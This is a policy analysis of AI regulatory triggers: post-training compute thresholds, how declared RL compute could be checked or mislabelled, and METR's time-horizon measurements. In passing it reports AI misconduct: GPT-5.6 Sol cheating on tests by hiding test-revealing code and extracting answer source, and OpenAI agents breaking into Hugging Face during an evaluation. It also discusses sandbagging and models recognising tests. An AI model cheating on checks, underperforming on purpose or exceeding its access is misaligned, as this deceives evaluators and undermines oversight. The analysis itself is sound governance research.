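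If each modified version counted as the original for the next round, the allowance would also grow. Four rounds of just under a third each would multiply the total compute of a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model by almost (4/3)^4, or 3.2, to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. No single round would make anyone a provider. This might happen without any intent to evade the threshold, if four companies each improved the previous one's model.

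SB 1047 had no rule for adding up compute across rounds either. It measured cost by market prices "at the start of fine-tuning", which suggests its drafters had a single run in mind. A company that fine-tuned a covered model twice, using 2 × 10^25 operations each time, could have argued that neither run reached the threshold.

MIRI's draft states its limits per run, although its commentary refers to the total operations used to train a model. Inspectors would have to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, so they would know about any series of such runs, but smaller runs need no approval. The team estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest group the agreement would leave unmonitored, could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. Twenty runs just below that size would add up to almost 2 × 10^23 FLOP in about five months. That is almost twice the post-training limit, but the draft would allow it unless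 the coalition treated them as one run.

The obvious fix is to add up all post-training in a model's line of descent since its last full assessment. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a developer that added 4 × 10^23 FLOP three times would cross it in the third round, and the count would return to zero after the new assessment. Only training that contributed to the current model's parameters should count. Developers often abandon one version and start again from the original pre-trained model, in which case the abandoned version's RL shouldn't count towards the new one.

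Adding up compute across post-training rounds is harder when a model passes between companies. Each company would need records from the earlier ones, and an open model's parameters don't come with a reliable history. A small firm could also cross the threshold with a trivial amount of fine-tuning because earlier companies had nearly reached it. Exempting companies whose own contribution is below a minimum, perhaps a tenth of the threshold, would protect such firms. It would also let a long chain of small modifications go unassessed, but that seems a smaller risk than letting one developer divide up a large run.

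### Pauses and reviews at OpenAI

A rule for post-training requires developers to know when a large run is about to begin and to be able to stop it. OpenAI showed in 2026 that it could do both. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while using smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI had already classed frontier RL runs among its highest-risk work and focused its monitoring on them.

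OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a misconfiguration. It resumed RL on 1 October, without internet access for frontier training, according to Singh's news agency report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its release to customers.

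These measures make a legal checkpoint before a large RL run look practical, at least for a company of OpenAI's size. But the stricter security imposed significant costs and delays on research, and Help Net Security reports that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers.

But OpenAI used criteria besides FLOP to decide which runs to control. Its monitoring rules apply to RL in which the model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A small run on a very capable model would therefore get more attention than a large run on a weak one, whereas an absolute post-training threshold would do the opposite. OpenAI could also identify these runs because it controls the chips and knows what each job is for. The public learned of the pauses from the company's own announcements, which don't show that a regulator could have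 found or measured the runs without OpenAI's help.

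## Checking declared reinforcement-learning compute

A regulator applying a plain compute threshold only has to check the total number of operations used to train a model. An RL weight or a post-training threshold also requires checking how those operations were divided between the stages of training. Chip inventories, electricity bills and cloud invoices help verify the total, but they don't show what each computing job was for.

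The JRC study *Training Compute Thresholds* describes checks for two kinds of non-compliance: under-reporting a model's compute and not declaring the model at all. A rule that treats RL separately also gives developers a reason to report all their compute but assign some of it to the wrong training stage. Most of the study's checks would not detect this.

### What each check shows about the split

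The easiest check is to compare estimates made in different ways. The JRC framework allows one estimate from chips and another from parameters, and the two can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest. Erben and colleagues would therefore treat a gap as evidence of non-compliance only if it were implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. The Commission could also make its own estimate from the electricity used in training. It can already request the figures for these comparisons, but they all come from the developer, and Erben and colleagues accept that comparing them would not detect fraudulent reporting.

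The comparison shows even less about how compute was split between pre-training and RL. The model in the earlier example used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^24 for RL. If its developer reported the RL compute as pre-training, the total would stay the same and the two estimates would still agree. The main sign would be lower reported chip utilisation for pre-training, because utilisation is lower during RL. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed in pre-training and 15% in RL, the reported pre-training figure would fall from 40% to about 33%, which is still within the usual range and so would not stand out.

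Cloud providers' records are more independent. For billing, a provider already tracks how many chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network suggest a large training run. These records give an upper bound on a customer's training compute, which can be enough for a plain threshold. If the bound is 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer used no other provider, the model is below the EU's threshold. But with w = 5, the weighted total for a model that used all 6 × 10^24 FLOP could range from 6 × 10^24 if none of it was RL to 3 × 10^25 if all of it was.

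The Commission would also face legal obstacles. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so it would need help from other governments or from the developers. The records are less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their providers for the data as proof of compliance.

Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This check is more promising for RL, because a long RL run could make a model stand out. But better data, distillation or longer reasoning could have the same effect. A regulator could narrow down the cause by testing a copy of the model saved before RL. If that copy performed as expected for its pre-training compute and the released model performed far better, post-training would be the likely cause. The size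 of the improvement wouldn't show how much compute the developer had used, because gains from RL vary widely between runs.

Employees usually know what a computing job was for, so whistleblowers are the only source on the list that could directly reveal a false label. Article 87 of the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and found whistleblower protection in five. They also note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A regulator can't rely on someone coming forward, and an engineer may not know how the legal department classified a run.

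The most thorough option is to have the chips keep logs that inspectors can read. Erben and colleagues think a complete system could be highly effective against false reports, but the technology isn't available yet and would need a worldwide effort. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) separates two functions such chips might have. They could produce signed measurements of the computation in a training run, which would verify the total compute. They could also classify workloads by stage, including pre-training, post-training and deployment, which a rule would need in order to weight the stages differently.

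### Why rollouts look like ordinary use

Classifying RL is difficult because generating rollouts is a form of inference. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, developers often generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve customers, such as vLLM and SGLang. In the measurements the paper collects, generation took between 49% and more than 90% of an RL step's time. During that time, the chips do much the same work as when the model answers users.

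A regulator might be able to distinguish training from other workloads using readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on these readings. It identified training with 98.2% accuracy, though it did worse on some deliberately disguised workloads of a kind absent from its training data. The readings don't expose the model's parameters or data, which makes the method easier for companies to accept. But the regulator would need hardware that stopped the operator from falsifying the readings.

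The method works largely because training includes a backward pass, which rollout generation lacks. The ordinary training runs that Rahman and Tajdari describe are supervised training and fine-tuning, so their accuracy figure doesn't show how well the classifier would handle RL. Even a perfectly accurate version of their classifier would probably group rollouts with deployment and RL updates with pre-training, which is the wrong division for applying an RL weight.

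A regulator that could tell RL updates from other training could estimate the minimum compute used to generate rollouts. An update takes about three times as much compute as generating the same tokens, so 9 × 10^23 FLOP of updates implies at least 3 × 10^23 FLOP of generation if the developer trains on each rollout once. Generation would have used more compute if the developer had discarded some rollouts.

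Rollouts do differ from ordinary use in some ways. In RL, the training program sends out tasks in batches, whereas customers send requests when they like. It also repeats tasks, and training repeatedly changes the model's parameters. In principle, a monitor could look for these patterns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes monitoring parameters in memory for changes, but it's unclear how to implement this or how reliable it would be.

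The same work also proposes letting inspectors see an operator's code temporarily while they record power and network readings from known workloads. They could then compare later readings with this baseline without seeing the code again. Inspectors could record a known RL run this way, but they would need a new recording whenever the developer substantially changed its methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge.

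Rollouts can also be generated in a different place from the updates. Chips in a large pre-training run constantly exchange data about how to change the parameters, so they need fast connections. Efficient inference needs only groups of dozens or low hundreds of well-connected chips, with little traffic between groups. A group that generates rollouts mainly needs to receive tasks and fresh copies of the parameters and send back the results.

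Developers have good commercial reasons to use this flexibility. *Rollout Efficiency* describes RLBoost, which generates rollouts on chips that a cloud provider can reclaim at short notice, and ROSE, which borrows idle chips from the systems that serve customers. Another system, AReaL-DTE, reportedly transfers updates between clusters about 20 times as fast by using the fact that less than 2% of a model's parameters change in each step. These methods are not meant to hide anything, but if the same chips serve customers and generate rollouts, a record of how long they ran no longer shows how much training they did.

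This also weakens checks on customers. Ansari notes that cloud providers can identify customers who book large, long training jobs more easily than those who send many small inference requests through software. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects customer checks and data-centre monitoring to become less effective as deployment spreads inference across more locations and suppliers. His argument is about deployment, but rollouts can be spread out for the same technical reasons.

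RL runs large enough to matter legally can still be too small for satellites to detect reliably at an undeclared site. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,000 chips for a month. At the lower utilisation typical of RL, it might take 2,600. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Even at a known site, satellite images couldn't show whether the chips were running RL or serving customers.

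### Accounting choices that lower the figure

A developer can lower its declared RL compute without hiding any chips by classifying some of that compute differently. The table shows, in units of 10^24 FLOP, how different classifications of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of RL would change the figure under each rule.

| How the developer books the RL | Plain total | Weighted total, w = 5 | Post-training total |
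|---|---|---|---|
| As pre-training | No change | −4.8 | −1.2 |
| As fine-tuning | No change | −4.8 | No change |
| As work outside the count | −1.2 | −6.0 | −1.2 |

When the developer reports the RL as other training, each operation counts once instead of five times, and the weighted total falls by 4.8 × 10^24. For a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, the total would fall from 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, to 7.2 × 10^24, which is below it.

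Some of these classifications would be defensible. A middle stage of training may mix ordinary text with the model's own solutions. The JRC study would exclude the generation of reusable synthetic data, so a developer could argue that attempts saved for later models belong in that category. A developer may also train a model on records of its work for paying customers. The model would have generated those answers anyway, so it seems reasonable to count the computation as deployment, even if the answers later serve the same purpose as rollouts. Ord notes that inference during training counts as training compute, but that doesn't settle how to classify inference that serves both training and deployment.

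Distillation can shift RL compute to another model's total. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 of RL, for a weighted total of 1.68 × 10^25. The developer then fine-tunes a second copy of the pre-trained model on the teacher's answers, using 10^23 FLOP. If the count leaves out the teacher's training, as the Commission's guidelines do, the student's total is only 1.9 × 10^24, although it may have gained much of what the teacher learned through RL.

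Distillation is common because smaller models cost less to run. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. He also describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeats. AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar cycle, but it's uncertain whether this would work as well for language models. If it did, and each round counted as a new model, most of the compute behind the final model could be counted under earlier models.

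Dividing the work between companies has a similar effect. One company might pre-train a model, another generate and score solutions, and a third train on them, so each would hold only part of the record. When a different company does large post-training, Erben and colleagues recommend notification once it is reasonably certain that the original and later training together will exceed the threshold. This works only if the companies share their compute figures.

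A developer could also split a run among several cloud providers. Rahman and Tajdari cite work by Seferis and Fist arguing that regulators can detect this, but the argument depends on each provider being able to classify the workloads on its own chips, which is difficult for rollouts.

### Records, audits and penalties

The most practical response is to require compute records for each stage. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notifying the Commission report how many chips they have allocated to each training phase and how heavily they expect to use them. A regulator could ask for this plan before training and the actual figures afterwards, with an explanation of any large difference. Thomson Reuters and Xiaomi have published breakdowns of their RL runs, so at least some developers can produce such records. Recording each job's purpose when it starts also makes it harder for a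 developer to choose a more convenient label once the total compute is known.

RL training gives auditors useful evidence because the training program needs each rollout's score and often the probability that the model gave to each token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a team speeding up rollout generation must check that the model generating the rollouts is still the one it is training, because the update assumes this. An auditor could choose a few training steps at random, load the version of the model saved at each one, and compare recalculated probabilities with the recorded ones. The audit would need a tolerance, since the software for generation and training can give slightly different results even with identical parameters.

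This would confirm the RL a developer had declared. Auditors would have to examine the other stages to find RL under another label. They could select jobs labeled as pre-training and check whether the data consisted of the model's own scored attempts. They could also rerun parts of those jobs, a method Koopmanschap and Barten found in three of the eight proposals they compared. Illinois already requires independent safety audits, but a compute audit would need different expertise and access to training data.

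Auditors might also find some evidence in a released model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) investigates whether access to a model's parameters is enough to tell if a developer used a particular task in RL. Tasks that the model could already do well tend to leave weaker traces. Even a reliable test would show only which tasks the developer used, not how many operations were used to train on them.

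A stronger rule would presume that any compute the developer couldn't explain was used for RL. This would give developers a reason to keep good records, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove what each job was for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar form of compute accounting, in which an operator shows that verified uses leave too little capacity for a forbidden training run.

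The presumption could penalize honest developers, though. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a declared run of 10^25 FLOP might use 1.5 × 10^25 on the hardware. With w = 5, a regulator that treated the difference as RL would add 2.5 × 10^25 to the weighted total of a model that might have had no RL.

Applying the presumption to a whole company would be worse. A company with 10,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If it couldn't account for 2% of them, the weighted amount would exceed the EU's threshold on its own. The presumption would have to cover only jobs connected to a particular model and allow for repeated calculations and measurement error. It would work best before release, when the developer has no customer traffic that could be mistaken for rollouts.

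Penalties can compensate for imperfect detection, but they have to be large when detection is unlikely. If a false classification saved a developer $5 million and auditors caught one in ten such cases, a fine would need to exceed $50 million to remove the expected gain. Such a fine would be unfair for a reasonable disagreement about how to classify a middle stage of training. Developers should therefore be able to ask the regulator for a ruling before the run, and the regulator should reserve the heaviest penalties for falsified records and concealed jobs.

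Transformer argues that companies are unlikely to lie to governments about expensive models. This is a good reason to trust large developers not to conceal an entire model, but a weaker reason to trust what they declare about RL. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a legally important RL run could be a small item in a large company's budget. A company and its lawyers also might not consider it lying to choose the most favourable of several plausible labels.

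Legislators could also write a rule that requires less information about the split. Ord suggests covering models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if post-training had prepared them to use a lot of inference. A regulator would still need the pre-training figure, but it wouldn't have to measure the RL, and it could often tell whether a model reasons at length by using the model. Ord warns that this would make the rule more complex and blur the clear line that makes compute thresholds useful. Developers could also dispute how much reasoning is enough for the lower threshold to apply.

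## Triggers based on measured autonomy

An autonomy trigger would depend on what the finished model can do, so the split between RL and other training would not matter. The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. METR designed it to track progress over years, but a legal limit would need a measure that can distinguish models only months apart.

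### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. One task is to train a simple classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes. Another is to train a robust image model, which takes about four hours.

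METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

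The testers then connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and carries out its commands. They choose and adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with limits on tokens and time. Afterwards they look for reward hacking and check that the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

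Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this step as a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

p(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is one half. For a success rate of 80%, (t / h)^k must equal 0.25, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/k). This is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap is wider when success falls more slowly with task length.

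*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply that k is about 0.81, which gives the rest of the curve.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
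| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

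### A four-hour limit

Suppose a law imposed duties on any model with a 50% horizon above four hours, or 240 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The table compares three of these estimates with the limit. It also includes METR's later figures for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

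| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper bound above 4 hours | Best estimate above 4 hours | Lower bound above 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | No | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

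The limit clearly separates o3 from Opus 4.6, but it falls inside the intervals for the two models in between. If the error in Opus 4.5's estimate is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-five chance that its true horizon is below four hours, so a developer with a lot of money at stake would dispute a finding that the model had crossed the limit.

METR's own revisions have also changed its estimates enough to move a model across such a limit. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Under a three-hour limit, METR's adding, removing and correcting some tasks would have triggered legal duties for GPT-5.

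METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. Most of these changes are probably noise, but METR found a statistically significant drop in scores for o3 and GPT-4o, which suggests that those two models performed slightly better with the old software.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which cut recent estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12 by April. A 20% cut would lower the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, which is still above a four-hour limit but no longer above a five-hour one.

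The human times are another source of error, especially for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the suite that take eight hours or more, and the rest are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. The horizon for Opus 4.5 could then be anywhere from about 139 to 736 minutes.

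METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Including their attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because many of them would have needed longer than the people who succeeded. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long than too short, since the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out.

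Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon doubles and the ratios between models stay the same. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

A legislature could set a relative limit, such as twice the horizon of a named reference model on the same tasks. Much of the error in the human completion times would then cancel out, unless the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that possibility without more data from METR. The reference model would also have to remain available. METR couldn't retest some older models in January because their developers had withdrawn them.

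### The longest tasks and the problem of cheating

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to measure the model's horizon. Its January suite has too few hard tasks for the latest models. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. The suite could not have been used to check whether a model exceeded a legal limit of 40 hours, about a working week.

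GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

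The estimate for Sol depends almost entirely on how the testers score these attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports the results of three scoring approaches.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

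The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Lawmakers would have to choose one of these approaches. Under METR's usual rule, a model that cheats where it could have done the task honestly gets a lower horizon, so a developer could stay below the limit by doing less to prevent cheating. Counting cheating as success is no better, since finding a bug in a scorer may take much less skill than doing the work. Retesting on repaired tasks would give a fairer result, but it takes time, and a capable model may find new bugs. METR also believes that the instructions in the scaffold affect how often a model cheats, so testers could change the score unintentionally.

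METR had no reliable time-horizon figure for Sol, but it concluded from other evidence that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research work and couldn't fully automate AI research. A regulator relying on expert judgment could have acted on that conclusion, but one applying a rule tied to the time horizon would have had no valid number to use.

METR published its newest results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on whether public models could speed up AI research, and they add in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*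 (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored. They didn't find any of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but people have to estimate how long the tasks take, because timing someone on a task that takes months is rarely practical. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but they need human judges, who may disagree. Both changes make the results more informative about current models but harder to defend in court.

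### What a rule would have to specify

"A time horizon above four hours" is too vague to be a legal test, because changing the required success rate alone can change a model's horizon by a factor of 30. On the curve fitted above, GPT-5's horizon is 25 minutes at 80% success, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and about 12.5 hours at 20%. An employer who wants to leave a model unsupervised needs a success rate of 80% or higher, while an attacker who can recognise a successful attempt and try again may need only 20%. METR can measure the 50% horizon most precisely, which is a good reason to use it, but the choice of success rate also affects which risks the rule covers.

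The rule would also have to specify the scaffold and the token budget. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that a test at one fixed inference budget can't describe a model that its developer later offers with a larger one. The paper proposes that developers declare the largest budget they will allow in deployment and that testers use that budget. This works for a model behind a company's own interface. Once anyone can download the parameters, the developer no longer controls the budget, and Caparelli Piochi would require only disclosure in the model's documentation. An agent can also call a model hundreds of times on one task, so a test based on a per-call limit could understate what the whole system can do.

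Another question is who runs the test and on what terms. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published about Sol.

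METR had much deeper access when four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says arrangements like this fall far short of the independence of bank examiners, because the companies still decide whether to grant access.

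A law requiring such a test would therefore need to give the tester a right of access and a right to report the full result to the regulator. The public version could leave out trade secrets. It would also help if developers paid into a common fund instead of hiring their own testers, since a tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

The rule must also specify whether the lower bound, the best estimate or the upper bound of a model's interval has to cross the limit. Horizons double about every 131 days on METR's figures since 2023, so this choice affects when the duties start. With an interval like that of Opus 4.5, they would start about four months later under the lower bound than under the best estimate, and about five months earlier under the upper bound. The upper bound seems right for a light duty, such as notifying the regulator and arranging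 a better test, but the lower bound is fairer for a duty that could stop a release.

Developers release models faster than METR can test them, which makes retesting difficult. METR's time-horizon page, whose latest logged update is from May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured horizon. METR tells readers not to treat its estimates as a complete record of the most capable models. A law that required a new test after every small update would need far more testing capacity than exists now. A post-training threshold could limit retests to models that have had substantial additional training. A developer would also need to retest after a large increase in the token budget or a major change of scaffold, since either can lengthen the horizon without any training.

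The last choice is whether to cover models that a company uses only internally. These can be more capable than anything on the market, and a company may give them access to its own code and computers for months before release. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimate of its rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. If the duties began only at release, the law would not cover the period when a model could do the most to speed up AI research or damage its developer's own systems.

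Together, these choices might produce a rule like this. A developer would have to notify the regulator when a model's best-estimate 50% horizon reached twice that of a reference model. An accredited tester would measure the horizon using a named version of a task suite and the largest token budget that the developer offers or uses itself. The first test would come before wide internal use, and the developer would need another after every 10^24 FLOP of further post-training. All the numbers are illustrative. The rule is much longer than a compute threshold, and developers could dispute each additional condition.

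### The nearest existing rules

EU law comes closest to an autonomy trigger. Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII when it does this. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* summarises them as technical inputs, results on benchmarks and other capability tests, and measures of reach such as the number of users. The criterion on capability tests includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

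The annex doesn't specify how to measure autonomy or how much of it is enough for a designation, and no single criterion is decisive. The Commission could therefore cite a long time horizon as one reason for it, but developers have no published threshold to check against. The JRC study *Training Compute Thresholds* cites Article 51(3) as giving the Commission the power to update capability indicators, which seems to allow it to add a time horizon without new legislation. Making a time horizon an automatic trigger, like the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, would probably require amending the Act.

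American legislators have also considered triggers based on capability. The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause was meant to keep the law from becoming obsolete as training methods improved. After industry objections, legislators replaced it with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the definition instead of broadening it. The original clause concerned general performance rather than autonomy, but it set a relative limit, the kind that best suits time horizons.

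President Biden's revoked executive order also began with a definition based on capability. The definition covered models that could perform well at tasks posing serious security risks, such as evading human control through deception. But the order's reporting duties depended on compute until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed criteria.

Developers have set their own autonomy thresholds in their safety frameworks, mostly for AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, and METR concluded that Sol had not reached it. Anthropic's policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its November assessment, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Thezvi reports that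 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from that assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold.

These thresholds measure how much AI speeds up a company's research, which is closer to the concern than the length of a coding task. But applying them requires access to the company's records and an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI. And since the company writes the policy, it decides what "dramatic" means. The American state laws already make developers publish safety frameworks, so a legislature could also require an outside judgment on whether a developer has crossed its own thresholds.

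Experts seem open to a trigger of this kind. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Participants generally agreed that different thresholds should use different metrics, with autonomy as one example. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. They saw the limits of current evaluations as an obstacle to capability thresholds. The researchers didn't ask them to choose a level of autonomy or a way to measure it.

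### Testing comes after training

MIRI's team chose compute limits for its draft agreement because nobody can test a model before it exists. By the time a test shows that a model has crossed an autonomy limit, the developer already has the parameters, and someone could steal or misuse them.

Testing during training would reduce this problem. Developers routinely save copies of a model during an RL run, and a rule could require them to test a copy each time the run uses a set amount of compute. A full METR evaluation takes at least a week or two, so developers might use a smaller set of long tasks for these checks and save the full evaluation for models near the limit. The scores could also help developers forecast when a model would cross the limit, although a change in the mix of training tasks could make the forecast wrong.

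Testing a model can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a developer needs strong security before it knows the result. Duties to secure the model's parameters and isolate the test environment would have to start before an autonomy trigger could apply, and training compute is the obvious basis for them. An autonomy trigger is better suited to later decisions, such as whether a model is ready for wide internal use or for customers.

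### Scores that are too low

Passing a test shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still be capable of it. The testers may have used a poor scaffold or too small a budget (weak elicitation). The model may also have underperformed deliberately, or its developer may have arranged for it to do so (sandbagging). Models increasingly recognise when they might be in a test, which makes sandbagging more plausible.

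A legal limit would make both problems worse by giving developers a reason to want low scores. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues saw a similar danger, that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. With developers, weak elicitation is probably the greater concern. A developer need not be dishonest to stop improving a scaffold while the model scores below the limit, and a regulator would find it difficult to prove that the developer should have tried harder.

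Testers have some ways to detect underperformance. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped it determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. For Sol, METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without some of the usual safeguards.

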